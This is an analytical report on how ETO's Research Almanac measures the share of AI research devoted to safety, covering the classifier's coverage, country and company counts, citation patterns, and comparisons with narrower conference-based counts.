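ETO replies that its definition is "broad by design", meant to capture many plausible ideas of safety, and warns readers with more specific concerns that its figures may describe a different body of research. This answers the first complaint better than the second. If even a broad category is a small part of AI research, research on advanced AI alone must be an even smaller part. But policy readers cannot use the Almanac's safety figures to measure the research they care about, because most of it is not in the category.

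### Whether the classifier recognises newer research

ETO wrote its definition and rules in 2023, and its published change log lists no retraining of the safety classifier through October 2025. The field has changed since then. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. "Jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, is now among the most frequent terms for harm in safety abstracts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that research on scheming (models secretly pursuing goals of their own) and on tests for dangerous capabilities had grown from almost nothing.

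ETO's classifier should age more slowly than a keyword search because it weighs many features of a text. An abstract about jailbreaks probably also mentions attacks or robustness, but one about scheming may contain fewer established safety terms. The classifier therefore probably misses a larger share of safety articles from 2024 than from 2019, though this is an inference and ETO has not published a test of it. If the share it finds had fallen from 80% to 70%, actual growth of 129% would appear as 100%.

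Old words can also take on new meanings. "Alignment", for example, can refer to human values or to matching images with text. If more papers use the second sense, the Almanac could wrongly count more of them as AI safety research. That would make growth look too high, so the overall effect on the growth figures is uncertain.

### Checking the tags article by article

Outsiders can test much of this, because the Emerging Technology Observatory has published the decisions of the Almanac's classifiers since April 2024. They appear in the Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, a free dataset covering every work in OpenAlex. The field for AI safety is "true" or "false", or empty if the work has no AI tag. An automated program updates the data monthly. CSET (2026) released version 5.17.0 on 25 May 2026 as a 2.8-gigabyte download. The files contain identifiers but not titles or abstracts, which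 users must look up in OpenAlex.

A researcher could estimate precision by reading the abstracts of 300 random articles tagged as safety and checking them against ETO's definition. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, apart from disagreements over the definition. Recall is harder to measure because safety articles are rare among those the classifier rejected. If the classifier performs as well across the corpus as it did in the test, about one in 170 rejected AI articles is about safety, so finding 100 of them would mean reading about 17,000 abstracts.

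An easier test would start from an existing list, such as the 2,328 papers that accompany *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, and measure the share of each year's papers that ETO tagged. A falling share would suggest that the rules are out of date. But the test would cover only conference papers chosen by a narrower definition, so it would barely test how ETO tags fairness research. Counts from the Overlay also would not exactly match the Almanac's, because OpenAlex is only one of the MAC's five sources.

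## How much AI research is about safety

By the Almanac's count, about 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024 concern safety. The better-known figure of 2% comes from the first release, though it also appears in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which introduced the second release.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
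| Growth | 315% | 312% | 66% (US) to 1,481% (India) |
| Share of AI articles | 2% | about 2% | about 3% |
| With US authors | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| With Chinese authors | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited, with US authors | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Top-cited, with Chinese authors | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The total in the last column comes from a calculation. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and gives this as 21% of the total:

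11,829 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 56,300

ETO rounds its percentages, so the total is approximate. The figures for the other countries put it between about 55,000 and 57,500. Dividing 56,000 by the 1.84 million AI articles in the same release gives 3.0%.

Rounding exaggerates the rise from 2% to 3% in the share of AI research about safety. ETO reported about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and the 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of that, so the share rose by about half a percentage point. Even that rise may not be real, because ETO also changed its data between the releases.

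In the first release's data, safety's share of each year's AI articles grew by a factor of about 1.9 from 2017 to 2022. The number of safety articles published per year grew to 4.15 times its 2017 level, while the number of all AI articles grew to 2.21 times its 2017 level. Safety's share averaged 2.5% over the six years. If both counts grew at steady rates, the share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. ETO noted an especially big jump in safety articles in 2023.

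In the first release's data, other parts of AI grew more slowly than safety: computer vision by 121%, natural language processing by 104% and robotics by 54%. But safety started from a much smaller base. Even robotics, the slowest-growing of the three, had about six times as many articles as safety.

### Safety's share in each country

The United States has the most safety articles. Among the leading countries, it also has the largest share of its AI research on safety:

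| Country | Safety articles | Share of its AI articles | Growth, safety | Growth, all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |

Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of American AI research and 1% of Chinese AI research in 2017–2021, so the gap has narrowed a little. In all six countries, safety research grew faster than AI research. Safety's share of Chinese AI output roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, while its share of American output rose by less than a quarter. ETO found that Chinese researchers concentrate more than American researchers on robotics and especially computer vision, which partly explains China's low share.

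Researchers cite safety articles more often than other AI articles. In the first release, the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In the second, the averages were 28 and 16. The current averages are 48 and 34 for the United States, and 36 and 22 for China. Safety articles are newer on average, so age cannot explain the difference.

A few articles receive most of these citations, however. In the United States, 14% of safety articles are top-cited, and they receive about 68% of the citations to American safety articles. Just under 14% of Chinese safety articles are top-cited, but the most-cited American articles receive more citations than their Chinese counterparts.

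### Why the American share halved

The American share of safety articles fell from 40% in the earlier release to 21% in the current one, but the number of American articles hardly changed, from about 12,000 (40% of 30,000) to 11,829. The number should have risen, because the current release replaces 2017 and 2018 with 2023 and 2024, and American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024. ETO's data for the years that both releases cover must therefore have changed, so that fewer articles from those years now count as American.

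The published American share of top-cited articles fell from 58% to 44% between ETO's first two releases. ETO initially wrote that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones, and that the difference might not be meaningful.

Missing affiliations probably explain part of the fall. The ten leading countries have 31,796 safety articles, at most about 56% of the total, so at least 44% have no known author in any of the ten, compared with 30% for AI as a whole. Among top-cited articles, the figures are 27% for safety and 6% for AI as a whole. Authors in other countries are unlikely to have written that many of the top-cited safety articles, so many of them probably have no country on record.

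Preprints may be the reason, because their records often lack affiliations and safety researchers publish many of their results on arXiv. Price (2026) reported in *Project Results From COMET* that COMET, a research-metadata project, had produced the first open affiliation data for all of arXiv, up to December 2025, by using a small language model to extract affiliations from the papers. The drop in OpenAlex's affiliation data that Jahn describes may have widened the gap.

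A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. About 24,500 safety articles have no known author in the ten leading countries. Suppose half of them come from other countries and half have no country recorded. If Americans wrote 37% of the second half, the same as their share of the ten-country total, the American share of all safety articles would be 29% instead of 21%. To bring it back to 40%, Americans would need to have written 44% of all 24,500, which would leave little room for Singapore, South Korea and the rest of Europe.

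Missing affiliations probably don't explain all of the American decline relative to China, though. If they had affected all countries equally, China's share would have fallen too, but it stayed at 12%. American safety articles outnumbered Chinese ones by 3.3 to 1 in the first release and by 1.7 to 1 in the current one. Chinese output also grew more than five times as fast as American output from 2019 to 2024.

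### Universities and companies

Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles in the current release (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), MIT (452), Stanford (445) and Berkeley (412). Three of the top ten organisations are from outside the United States, including the Technical University of Munich. In the second release, Tsinghua was the only one. Tsinghua also has the most top-cited safety articles (145), ahead of Carnegie Mellon (126) and Google (119), but Google's articles average 540 citations each, compared with 163 for Tsinghua's.

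Among companies, Google and Microsoft lead:

| Company | Safety articles | Share of its AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 363 | 7.9% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 7.0% |
| IBM | 241 | 9.0% |
| Amazon | 194 | 7.9% |
| Tencent | 162 | 4.8% |
| Alibaba | 125 | 3.4% |
| Meta | 124 | 7.1% |
| Robert Bosch | 93 | – |
| Nvidia | 83 | 5.1% |
| Baidu | 76 | 4.2% |

Of the ten companies, nine have a known safety share, and all nine are above the 3% average for AI research. Even so, the ten companies together wrote at most about 3% of all safety articles.

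OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies well known for safety research, are not on the list. One reason is that they publish few papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 64 papers from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 969 from Google DeepMind. These counts cover all of the companies' generative AI research, not only safety. They use fractional counting, so the Almanac's method would give higher numbers.

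Databases also miss some of what the two companies publish. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, one of the Almanac's five sources, so they collected the company's papers from its website and from a dataset assembled for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers, so some of Anthropic's may be there without the company's name. The Almanac would count such papers toward the safety total but not toward Anthropic.

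Datasets can also omit OpenAI's best-known work. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, but Strauss and colleagues' data contained only an earlier version, with no citations recorded.

Much safety work never becomes an article. Researchers post results on online forums, and companies describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Companies also keep some safety work internal. Semafor pointed out that technology companies would also argue that safety is built into their ordinary work. But companies keep much of their other research secret too, especially research that makes their best models more capable, so including all unpublished work could lower safety's share.

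*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the share of safety research in the companies' own publications. A program collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and Google's Gemini judged from the titles alone which ones were about safety. The estimated safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

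The fall at Anthropic is weak evidence of a change in its research. The company may be writing more about products such as Claude Code, and the program did not cover a separate site where Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts. Comparing levels across companies is also unreliable, because a paper in DeepMind's index is a different kind of publication from a post on a company blog.

### The 2% figure in public debate

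The Almanac's estimate soon reached a wide audience through an article in *Science*. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, citing the Almanac and an earlier CSET study by Toner and Acharya. Acharya also co-wrote the *Science* article. They used the figure to argue that humanity puts far more resources into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

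The figure supports Bengio and colleagues' argument about the imbalance, but it is little help in deciding how large the budget should be. The share of articles can differ from the share of spending, since one article may report an experiment that cost millions and another an argument that took a week to write. Bengio and colleagues also justified the third by the stakes rather than deriving it from the 1–3%, and described it as comparable to spending on AI capabilities. Their priorities also include tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks, with powerful future systems in mind. Research on these priorities alone is probably a smaller share of AI research than the Almanac's broad category.

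Seven weeks earlier, a Semafor writer had interpreted the number differently. While discussing the view that people exaggerate AI's risks, the writer remarked that 30,000 safety papers "sounds significant" for such a new technology, and asked how many papers on car safety came out before the Model T. The comparison is weak, because AI was already in wide use by 2022. But the writer is right that 30,000 articles is a substantial body of research, even if other AI research is some 40 times larger.

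### Why a narrower count gives a higher share

Recent figures from the main machine learning conferences are much higher than 3%. In 2026, researchers used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS into four classes, based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covered mainly misalignment and the risks of advanced AI. Explainability and fairness, which ETO counts as safety, went into other classes.

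| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2024, the conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were about safety, compared with 3% in the Almanac. A lower share is expected because the conference count uses a narrower definition. The higher conference figures are for single recent years, while the Almanac's is an average over those six years. Three quarters of the conference safety papers date from 2025 and 2026.

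The choice of venues also raises the share, because these conferences mainly publish research on machine learning methods. The Almanac's AI total also includes a great many articles that apply AI to other work and seldom focus on the AI system's safety. For example, ETO lists the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, among the ten companies with the most AI articles. Strauss and colleagues got even higher shares by looking only at generative AI research from a few leading institutions. They classed 16% of the papers from five companies and 12% of those from six American universities as safety and reliability research, though their definition was broader than the conference count's.

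Most of the growth at the conferences came from researchers outside the specialised safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of these organisations or to a funder of safety research. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available did.

The conference figures are good evidence that interest in safety has risen sharply among machine learning researchers since 2023, but they do not show that 8% of all AI research now concerns safety. The 999 safety papers from 2026 would make up less than 2% of the safety articles in the Almanac's current release. Safety's share of the AI research in the Almanac will therefore rise noticeably only if safety research has also grown in the journals and smaller conferences that publish most of its articles.
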